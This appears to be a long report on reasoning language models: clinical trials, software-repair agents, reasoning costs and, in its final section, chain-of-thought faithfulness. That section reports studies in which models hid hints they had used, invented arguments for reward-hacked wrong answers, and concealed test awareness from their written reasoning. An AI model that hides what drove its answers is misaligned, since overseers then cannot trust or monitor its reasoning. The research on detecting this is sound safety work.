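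Two studies in Kenya tested AI advice during real visits. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Clinicians who had it kept more complete notes and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) note these findings in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, their report on a randomised trial of an almost identical tool.

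In that trial, experts also judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. The trial involved 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly chose 52 of the officers to use the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

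Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without. These raw rates are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

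Clinicians produced better work with the tool. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes appropriate when the clinician had used it. The AI group also spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost $0.04 per patient.

Better notes may have made little difference to patients partly because most recovered anyway. Another likely reason is that clinicians often did not follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

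The tool ran on GPT-4o, a standard model, so the trial doesn't directly show what a reasoning model would achieve. But most of the reviewed advice was already sound, and a more accurate model would not by itself make clinicians more likely to follow its advice. Detecting an effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would also take a much larger trial, perhaps of more than 100,000 patients.

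Google tested a chatbot called AMIE that interviewed patients before they saw a doctor. The study took place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025 and appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Physicians watched every conversation and did not have to stop any of the 98 analysed, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. They found one invented statement and added missing clinical information in five conversations.

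AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, as Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports. Doctors read the transcript before 44 of the visits. They found it helpful in preparing for 33 of these and thought it could have changed their approach in 25. These results suggest the chatbot was useful, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group, took place at a single hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. The study could not show that patients fared better with AMIE than without it, and 98 conversations are too few to reveal rare but serious mistakes.

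### Fixing real software

o1's high rating in simulated programming contests was also a poor guide to ordinary software work. A contest problem states exactly what the program should do. A programmer fixing a reported fault usually has to find the cause in a large body of existing code and repair it without breaking anything else. SWE-bench Verified tests this with real problems that people reported in open-source software. A model works on each one as an agent, meaning that it can run commands, edit files and see the results, and it gets credit if the repaired software passes a set of tests.

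Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, used this benchmark to study 19 models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. At its high reasoning setting, o1 fixed 29.1% of the problems. In 3,908 runs of these models, the researchers found that some agents kept reasoning about what would probably happen when they could have run a command to find out. The researchers called this overthinking, a term others used for solving easy sums repeatedly.

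The agents made three kinds of mistakes. Some kept extending their plans while leaving an error unfixed. Others issued several commands at once without waiting to see whether the first had worked, even though each command depended on the one before. A third group stopped early because they predicted the result instead of checking it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, rated each run for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being told whether the repair had succeeded. Its ratings closely matched those of four experts on 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and standard models 2.2. Models with higher ratings also fixed fewer problems, but overthinking may not have caused the failures, because smaller models tended to have higher ratings and would probably have fixed fewer problems anyway.

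Cuadron and colleagues got better evidence by comparing several runs on the same problem. They ran o1 two or three times at its low reasoning setting and kept the run with the lowest overthinking rating:

| How o1 worked | Problems fixed (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low setting, one run | 21.0 | $400 |
| Low setting, best-rated of two runs | 27.3 | $800 |
| Low setting, best-rated of three runs | 30.3 | $1,200 |
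| High setting, one run | 29.1 | $1,400 |

The ratings therefore helped identify successful runs, even among runs of the same model on the same problem. But Claude read the whole record of the agent's actions, so it may have been responding to other signs that a run was going badly.

More reasoning did not simply lead to more overthinking. o1's average overthinking rating was slightly lower at its high reasoning setting (2.4) than at its low one (2.8), and DeepSeek-R1 was rated about the same as the standard model DeepSeek-V3.

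The way o1 issued its commands made a much larger difference. In the runs above, it wrote them as ordinary text. When the researchers switched to function calling, a structured format for using tools that o1 supported directly, the share of problems it fixed at the high setting rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking rating fell from 2.4 to 1.1. On a separate test of tool use, the same change raised its score only from 36% to 41%, so the researchers doubted that the format alone explained the improvement.

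Cuadron and colleagues did not give the same problems to professional programmers, so their results don't show how o1 compared with them. A project's maintainers might also reject a repair that passes the tests, because working code can still be hard to read or maintain.

Agents have become much better since then. By late 2026 they could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This heavy use is a sign that programmers find them valuable, but to measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar projects done with and without agents, counting the time people spend checking and correcting the code.

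## When were the extra cost and delay worth paying?

Users pay for the extra text that reasoning models write and wait while the models write it, so a small gain in accuracy may not be worth it. Users of the first products had to choose between two separate models, and the reasoning model lacked many ordinary features. Developers later made reasoning a setting on a single model.

### How hidden reasoning adds to the bill

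AI companies usually charge developers by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input). OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though it hides them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

OpenAI listed o1-preview at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 200-token question with a 300-token answer would cost 2.1 cents. If the model also wrote 5,000 reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output, the total would rise to 32.1 cents, about 15 times as much.

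Prices per token varied widely between models. In March 2025, Willison (2025) noted that o1-pro cost ten times as much as o1-preview and 1,000 times as much as OpenAI's cheapest model. The price on OpenAI's *o3* page is much lower. The same question would cost:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | 300 output tokens | 300 output tokens plus 5,000 for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
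| o1-pro | $150 and $600 | 21 cents | $3.21 |
| o1-preview | $15 and $60 | 2.1 cents | 32.1 cents |
| o3 | $2 and $8 | 0.3 cents | 4.3 cents |

The third column is hypothetical, because these models always reasoned. A user who wanted a quick answer would have chosen a standard model, which usually also cost less per token. This price difference is partly why running planning problems on o1-preview cost about 65 times as much as running them on GPT-4o.

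The reasoning tokens also cause the delay, because a model writes its tokens one after another. Suppose it writes 50 tokens per second. The 300-token answer then takes 6 seconds, and the user can start reading almost immediately. If the model writes 5,000 reasoning tokens first, the user waits 100 seconds for the answer to begin. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's warning that requests could take from a few seconds to several minutes.

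A user can pay for reasoning and get no answer. Developers can cap the number of output tokens, and a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning stops before it answers. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. At o1-preview's price, a response that used all 25,000 would have cost $1.50.

### A rule for deciding

Longer thinking is worth paying for when

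gain in accuracy × value of a correct answer > added cost + added delay × value of time

Here, the value of a correct answer is what someone would pay to get it instead of a wrong one. The rule simplifies a method from Zellinger and Thomson's *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They add up the price of the answer, the cost of waiting and the expected cost of a mistake, and choose the model with the lowest total.

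In the o1-preview example, reasoning added 30 cents and 100 seconds. If a person whose time is worth $30 an hour has to wait, the delay costs another 83 cents. Dividing the added cost by the gain in accuracy shows how much a correct answer must be worth:

| Gain in accuracy | Nobody is waiting | Someone is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | $1.50 | $5.67 |
| 5 percentage points | $6.00 | $22.67 |
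| 1 percentage point | $30.00 | $113.33 |

Zellinger and Thomson compared six reasoning and standard models on hard problems from MATH. When delay cost nothing, reasoning models were the better choice if a mistake cost more than $0.01 (according to the paper's abstract) or $0.20 (according to its detailed results). When delay was priced at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10 per mistake.

The cost of a mistake is the hardest number to estimate. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson started from the average malpractice payout, about $500,000. They estimated that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives an expected cost of $333 per error. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so the true cost should be much higher.

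They concluded that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model available, because mistakes cost far more than tokens. That is sound advice for problems like the ones they tested, where reasoning models are much more accurate. But if reasoning doesn't improve accuracy on a task, it isn't worth paying for, no matter how valuable a correct answer is.

### Which tasks gained

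When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it reported that raters had compared unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts. The raters preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. The answers they preferred may not have been the correct ones.

The same month, Sprague, Yin and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers. Writing out steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (ones a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

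"To CoT or Not to CoT?" also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions, and again found that chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Chains of thought made little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension.

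To find out why, the researchers separated planning from execution. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The researchers then had the model answer directly from the plan, had it work through the plan step by step, or ran the plan on a computer. On many of the tests, having a plan did not account for most of the gain. Working through the steps helped more, and running the program usually helped most. For calculations, then, a model with a suitable tool may do better than one that only writes longer reasoning.

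Sprague and colleagues tested standard models with chain-of-thought prompts, so their results don't necessarily apply to models trained to reason. More recent evidence suggests a similar but somewhat broader pattern. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks. They divided the gain in percentage points by the ratio of tokens used with reasoning to tokens used without it, so a gain of 5 points for 5 times as many tokens scores 1.

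Competition mathematics, programming and following detailed instructions all averaged above 1. Following instructions is not primarily a mathematics or logic task, though following several at once also requires keeping track of constraints. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, but it scored low because it depends heavily on recalling facts. A task's difficulty alone was therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning would help.

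GPQA Diamond also scored low, and Wani and colleagues classified it as a test of recall. That label is doubtful because o1 had beaten GPT-4o by 33 percentage points on the test's physics questions. Newer standard models do better on the test, and the smaller room for improvement may explain the low score just as well.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that switching on thinking raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1%, while its average output grew from 1,943 tokens to 8,728. Even at o3's price of $8 per million output tokens, the extra text would cost about 5 cents per answer. If the delay didn't matter, thinking would be worth paying for whenever a correct answer was worth more than about 23 cents.

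### Skipping the thinking

A model trained to reason can still do well without a long reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They filled its reasoning section with a sentence stating that it had finished thinking, so the model went straight to its solution.

With a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, when it skipped the thinking and 28.9% when it didn't. Such a low limit favours skipping the thinking, because a model that reasons at its usual length may still be exploring ideas when the researchers force it to answer. With about 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt.

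Skipping the thinking worked better when the model could make many attempts at once. On formal proofs, which a program can check, this gave better results than ordinary thinking, with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. For some other problems, the researchers picked the answer in which the model had the most confidence. On one set of olympiad problems, this was more accurate than ordinary thinking and took a ninth of the time.

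These results do not show that training a model to reason is unnecessary. The model still wrote out its solution step by step, and it did much better on the AIME than a similar model without that training. One practical difficulty is that models often reason even when a prompt tells them to go straight to the answer, as the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes.

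Telling a reasoning model to think step by step usually achieved little. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each model the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times. Compared with asking for a direct answer, the instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds.

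These models were already trained to reason, so the experiment measured the value of the instruction rather than of reasoning itself. The report concludes that the gain rarely justifies the wait. At $30 an hour, 15 seconds of a worker's time costs 12.5 cents, so under the decision rule a gain of 3 points would pay for the delay once a correct answer was worth more than about $4. The report's conclusion therefore applies better to quick questions than to important ones.

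The instruction helped most of the standard models more, with average gains of up to 13.5 points, but it made some of them less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points, because it sometimes reasoned its way to a wrong answer on questions it would otherwise have got right.

### Early limits and practitioners' advice

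Access limits and missing features often ruled out a reasoning model before price became a concern. At launch, ChatGPT subscribers could send o1-preview only 30 messages a week, VentureBeat reported. Developers could use it in their own software only if they had spent at least $1,000 with OpenAI. Willison noted that it also could not use tools, accept a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) or display an answer while writing it. He expected to keep using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most things.

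The lack of tools was a particular problem for programming. In *What role does LLM reasoning play for software tasks?* (2025), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks described debugging as an ideal use for reasoning. But a programmer typically forms a guess, looks up code to test it and thinks again. As far as the technologist could tell, o1 and R1 could not look anything up while reasoning. The technologist had not yet found a case where o1 gave noticeably better results than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a good programming tool. This was one person's experience, but it fits o1's modest early results on real software repairs.

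Thoughtworks (2025) rated reasoning models "Assess" in the April edition of its Technology Radar, a guide to new tools and techniques. "Assess" means worth exploring and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". Thoughtworks jokingly called the models "Slower AI" and preferred standard models for summaries, content generation and fast chatbots. It recommended reasoning models for science and engineering, and for complex problems and decisions, including judging other models' output.

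It also recommended using reasoning models' traces to explain answers, which assumes that a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Its advice about judging needed a caution too, since o3-mini had given far too many points to flawed olympiad proofs.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the period of o3 and o4-mini, called reasoning models "planners" and standard models "workhorses", and suggested combining them. In one example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sorted out the details of a customer's order and matched them to the returns policy, then o3-mini made the final decision about the refund. The guide also advised developers to keep prompts simple and not to ask reasoning models to think step by step.

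In the guide, some of OpenAI's customers described large gains. A company that screens products for sale online reported that accuracy on its hardest images rose from 50% with GPT-4o to 88% with o1. OpenAI chose these examples to promote its models and gave few details of the tests, so the examples show that large gains were possible but not how common such gains were. OpenAI also states in the guide that reasoning models often ask clarifying questions instead of guessing, which is hard to reconcile with their poor results on questions with a missing premise.

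### Effort settings and automatic routing

After Claude 3.7 Sonnet made thinking optional, other companies soon offered similar controls. Google let developers set a thinking budget for Gemini 2.5. OpenAI offers a choice of effort levels, and in its guide for GPT-5.5 it suggests these uses:

| Effort | Suggested uses |
|---|---|
| None | Voice, fast information retrieval, classification |
| Low | Drafting, data analysis, customer support |
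| Medium (the default) | Coding agents, research, spreadsheets and slides |
| High | Difficult debugging, deep planning, long research |
| Extra high | Security reviews and long tasks that run in the background |

OpenAI advises using the highest effort level only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Wani and colleagues found that increasing effort usually brought diminishing returns. Moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra high effort raised its accuracy on GPQA Diamond by only 0.3 points, and in some other cases more effort lowered accuracy.

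Developers may pay for high effort without choosing it. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 5 uses high effort and adaptive thinking when a request specifies neither. The study compared settings on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, with five attempts per problem at each setting. Accuracy differed by 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance, though the data were also compatible with a gain of up to 4.7 points. For some users, a 4.7-point gain would be worth the extra cost.

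OpenAI's newer models can also call tools partway through their reasoning, so they can look something up and then continue, as the Thoughtworks technologist had wanted.

Software can also choose how much thinking a question gets. GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it requires, according to *Exstill*. *AdaptThink* (2025) instead trains a single model to choose whether to think. In its experiments, thinking brought notable benefits only on hard problems.

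A simpler arrangement is a cascade, which sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to a stronger one if the first model's confidence is low. The user then pays and waits for both models. Zellinger and Thomson found that using the stronger model from the start usually worked better, even when a mistake cost as little as $0.10. The exception was a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the stronger model alone even when each mistake cost up to $10,000. Llama was comparatively inaccurate by itself, but its confidence was a good guide to when it was likely to be wrong, which is what a cascade needs from its first model.

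*Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) also used Llama 3.1 405B as the first model and let the system pass up to 20% of questions to a person. When Llama handled 60% of the work, the delay fell by about 40% and average accuracy stayed above 90%, compared with about 69% for Llama alone. Some of that accuracy came from leaving difficult questions to people, whose time also costs money.

### Did reasoning become cheaper?

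In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to about 5-fold a year two years later.

In the main example from one analysis, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025. The analysis names the model as o3 but gives the release date of o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. Competition probably contributed to the fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the per-token price premium for reasoning models fell from 83× to 0.51× within two quarters, and attributes the drop to DeepSeek-R1.

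Users' bills did not fall as fast. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices fell by about 52% a year, much more slowly than the 92% implied by a 13-fold drop. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price of each token fell.

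Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu followed prices across the market. Someone satisfied with the performance of early 2025 models can now buy it for very little, but someone who keeps moving to newer models that write longer traces may save nothing. Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included, and excluding those with signs of contamination changed it greatly.

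A model with a low price per token can also cost more per correct answer. In *OckBench* (2025), a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters used an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while one with 397 billion parameters used 26,200 and got 67.5% right. The smaller model needed about 14 times as many tokens for each correct answer, so it would have been cheaper per correct answer only if its price per token was less than a fourteenth of the larger model's.

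Lower prices do not remove the delay. At o3's current price, the 5,000 reasoning tokens in the earlier example cost 4 cents. If they still take 100 seconds to write, a worker paid $30 an hour who needs the answer before continuing loses 83 cents' worth of time, so the wait now costs more than the tokens. The delay matters much less when an agent works in the background while the user does something else.

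## Does the written reasoning say what influenced the answer?

Thoughtworks recommended using traces to explain a model's answers, and OpenAI hoped to monitor traces for signs of manipulation. Both uses depend on the trace being faithful, meaning that it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. In 2025 several research groups tested this, mostly by giving models a hint and checking whether the trace mentioned it. Reasoning models mentioned the hints more often than standard models did, but still left them out in most cases.

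### Faithful, correct and readable

If a model uses a mistaken rule and its trace shows that rule, the trace is faithful even though the answer is incorrect. A model might also copy an answer from a note in the prompt and then write a sound derivation that played no part in its choice, which would make the trace correct but unfaithful. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, therefore propose judging traces on both faithfulness and validity (roughly, whether the steps are sound).

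Readability is also separate from faithfulness. R1-Zero's traces were hard to follow because they mixed languages, but that doesn't show that they left anything out. DeepSeek gave R1 a clearer style, which is not evidence that its traces were faithful.

Researchers usually control one influence on the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. They can't compare the trace with everything a large network computes, because nobody has a full account of that computation.

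### How a hint test works

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Saturn. The correct answer is Jupiter. A hint test has four steps:

1. The researcher asks the question without a hint, and the model answers B.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
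3. If the model still answers B, the researcher leaves the question out of the count. If it answers D, the hint probably changed its answer.
4. The researcher reads the trace behind each changed answer. One trace might favour Jupiter at first but then defer to the professor. Another might argue that Saturn spins fastest because it is so light, and never mention the professor.

The disclosure rate is the share of changed answers whose traces mention the hint. If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the traces for 50 of those 200 mention it, the rate is 25%.

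Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, which could distort the count of answers changed by a hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that this happened about 1% to 5% of the time, whereas their hints usually changed 10% to 30% of answers. The hints therefore probably caused most of the changes they counted.

The result also depends on what counts as mentioning an influence. Chua and Evans used a language model as the judge and told it to be strict. A trace had to indicate that the professor's opinion had affected the choice; repeating the opinion was not enough.

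Miles Turpin and three co-authors introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they gave models a few worked multiple-choice examples and reordered the options so that the correct answer was always A. This made the models more likely to choose A on the next question. The models then explained their choice without ever mentioning the order. These were standard models, such as GPT-3.5, so the study left open whether models trained to reason at length would do better.

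### Anthropic's tests of Claude and DeepSeek-R1

In April 2025 Anthropic published the results of hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers used six kinds of hint, some pointing to the right answer and others to a wrong one. Some were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or the answer hidden in what looked like the question's metadata. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer, with the model left to decide whether to use it.

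The researchers identified cases in which the model had used the hint, then checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned it. In one such case, Claude answered D to the original question but C when the metadata pointed to C. On average across the kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the group that included the unauthorised-access hint, Claude mentioned the hint more often than R1 did, in 41% of cases compared with 19%. An average over several hints is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat any particular one.

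Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. Difficulty may explain part of the difference in length, because models write more on hard questions anyway.

Anthropic also tested whether more training would increase disclosure. The researchers suspected that the models often didn't need their traces to answer the test questions, and that a model that relied more on its trace would reveal more in it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the results. Relative to its starting level, the disclosure rate at first rose by 63% on questions from MMLU and 41% on questions from GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

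In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. This is a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often invented a case for the wrong answer. Anthropic's example is a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to "fish". A model might write a long argument for fish and never mention the hint.

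In this experiment, the reward depended on following the hint, so the models had a strong incentive to use it and no incentive to report it. The results show that developers can't rely on traces to reveal this kind of cheating, but they don't establish how often models cheat in ordinary training.

Anthropic acknowledged that the tests were somewhat contrived and covered only multiple-choice questions and two companies' models. It also suggested that on harder tasks a model might have to write out its real reasoning to succeed, which would make monitoring easier. A later OpenAI study casts some doubt on that suggestion. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI found that its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra could increasingly solve difficult tasks without writing detailed intermediate steps.

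### Reasoning models compared with standard models

Low disclosure rates don't mean that training a model to reason makes its explanations worse. Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with standard models and found that the reasoning models usually mentioned hints far more often:

| Hint | Best standard model (%) | QwQ-32B-Preview (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
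| A Stanford professor's opinion | 13 | 47 | 68 | 59 |
| A black square beside the right answer in the examples, and beside one option in the question | 3 | 17 | 35 | 25 |
| A long argument for one option | 2 | 16 | 47 | 34 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| The user doubts the answer and asks "Are you sure?" | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

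DeepSeek-V3, the standard model built on the same base as R1, mentioned the professor 7% of the time. R1 mentioned the hint between about 0% and 59% of the time, depending on the hint. Chua and Evans speculated that post-training makes some influences seem more acceptable to mention than others. Deferring to an expert may look more respectable than giving in to a user's doubts.

A model that writes long traces might mention a hint because it mentions everything. To check for this, the researchers also measured how often models credited a hint that had not changed their answer. The reasoning models still did better when the researchers accounted for these false alarms.

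The style of the traces seems to have affected how often models mentioned a cue. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output mentioned the professor 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. The fine-tuned model had picked up much of R1's tendency to mention cues by imitation, without reinforcement learning of its own, but it mentioned the black squares only 9% of the time. Instructing standard models to include every relevant factor in their reasoning made no significant difference.

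### Ordinary questions with no planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting answers in the questions, since users rarely do so. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films, and then asked the same questions with the two things swapped. One answer should be yes and the other no. A model that keeps answering yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be following a single consistent line of reasoning.

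For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the published example, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example for that question, it reasoned that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

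The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten attempts at each question. They flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

These are some of the results:

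| Model | Pairs flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on (1,024 tokens) | 0.04 |

Turning on Claude's thinking mode cut the number of flagged pairs from about 89 to 2. The number rose slightly when the researchers raised the thinking budget to 64,000 tokens. The model had declined to answer some questions for lack of information when the budget was small, but with the larger budget it reasoned for longer and made up a justification for an answer.

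These rates aren't directly comparable with the hint-test results, though they look far better. A hint test counts only answers that a hidden influence has changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many that the model got right. R1's rate of 0.37% therefore doesn't mean that the model reveals 99.63% of the influences on its answers. The strict conditions also leave out weaker biases.

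Some flagged pairs may also not involve a hidden bias, because swapping the two names might change which facts the model recalls, and different facts might lead to different answers. The researchers acknowledged that they had not ruled this out, but they could partly detect the bias in the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. This suggests that the model sometimes leaned towards an answer first and argued for it afterwards.

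In a related fault, a model working on a difficult mathematics problem would jump to the correct answer by an illogical step and present the result as proved. When shown the same step separately, the model classified it as illogical.

Newer methods test for other omissions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour by experimentally changing part of a situation. In a reasoning model, it found traces that contained no false reasons but left out so much that a reader could not have predicted what the model did.

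Anthropic has also built a tool that describes a model's internal activity in English and is trained to reconstruct the activity from that description. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer. The model refused on ethical grounds, and its visible reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the tool's descriptions included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected suspicion of a test more than 5% of the time, while written suspicion stayed near zero in most of them. The tool's descriptions may contain mistakes, but they suggest that written reasoning can omit something important even when nobody has planted a hint.

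### Is a trace unfaithful if it leaves out a hint?

Critics of hint tests argue that an omission may mean only that the trace is incomplete. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025; published at ACL 2026) point out that a transformer spreads its computation across many parts of the network, so any account of it in ordinary language has to be selective. A trace might leave out the professor and still accurately describe other influences on the answer.

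Researchers first repeated the usual hint test on three small standard models. By the usual rule, at least 80% of the traces behind changed answers were unfaithful. They then applied other measures to the same traces, including one that replaces the trace with dots to see whether the answer changes. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test passed another measure.

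Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated "faithful@k", which, by analogy with pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. They reasoned that if a model omits the hint only because each trace is selective, some of its other traces should include it. For the professor hint, faithful@k reached nearly 90% with 16 traces for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For the metadata and black-square hints, sampling more traces made little difference.

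This is weaker evidence than the 90% suggests. If a model mentions a hint in 13% of independent traces, at least one of 16 traces will mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but someone who reads a single trace will find no mention of it 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argued that chance was an unlikely explanation because results differed between hints, but the same pattern could appear if the hints had very different starting rates. At a rate of 0.1% per trace, 16 attempts would raise the figure to only 1.6%.

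Their other argument concerns how the hint affects the answer. A hint might act directly, with the trace serving only as a justification, or it might change the reasoning in the trace, which then changes the answer. They separated these effects by combining prompts and traces in different ways. In this invented example, the last column is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
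|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| No hint | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 35% |

The direct effect is 20 percentage points (30 − 10), and the effect through the trace is 25 points (35 − 10). For the professor hint, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint therefore influenced the written reasoning, which in turn influenced the answer, even though the trace never mentioned the hint.

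The result is evidence that such traces are more than excuses written after the decision, but it doesn't make them safe to rely on. A reader would see the argument for Saturn that helped produce the answer, but would not learn that the model made it because of a professor's opinion. That influence may be the most important fact for a user deciding whether to trust the answer.

The researchers also tested larger models, including Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on. Qwen3-32B mentioned hints more often when the researchers took more samples, even for the metadata and black-square hints. But with the metadata hint, its reasoning traces made the hinted answer less likely, so the findings from small standard models don't fully apply to reasoning models.

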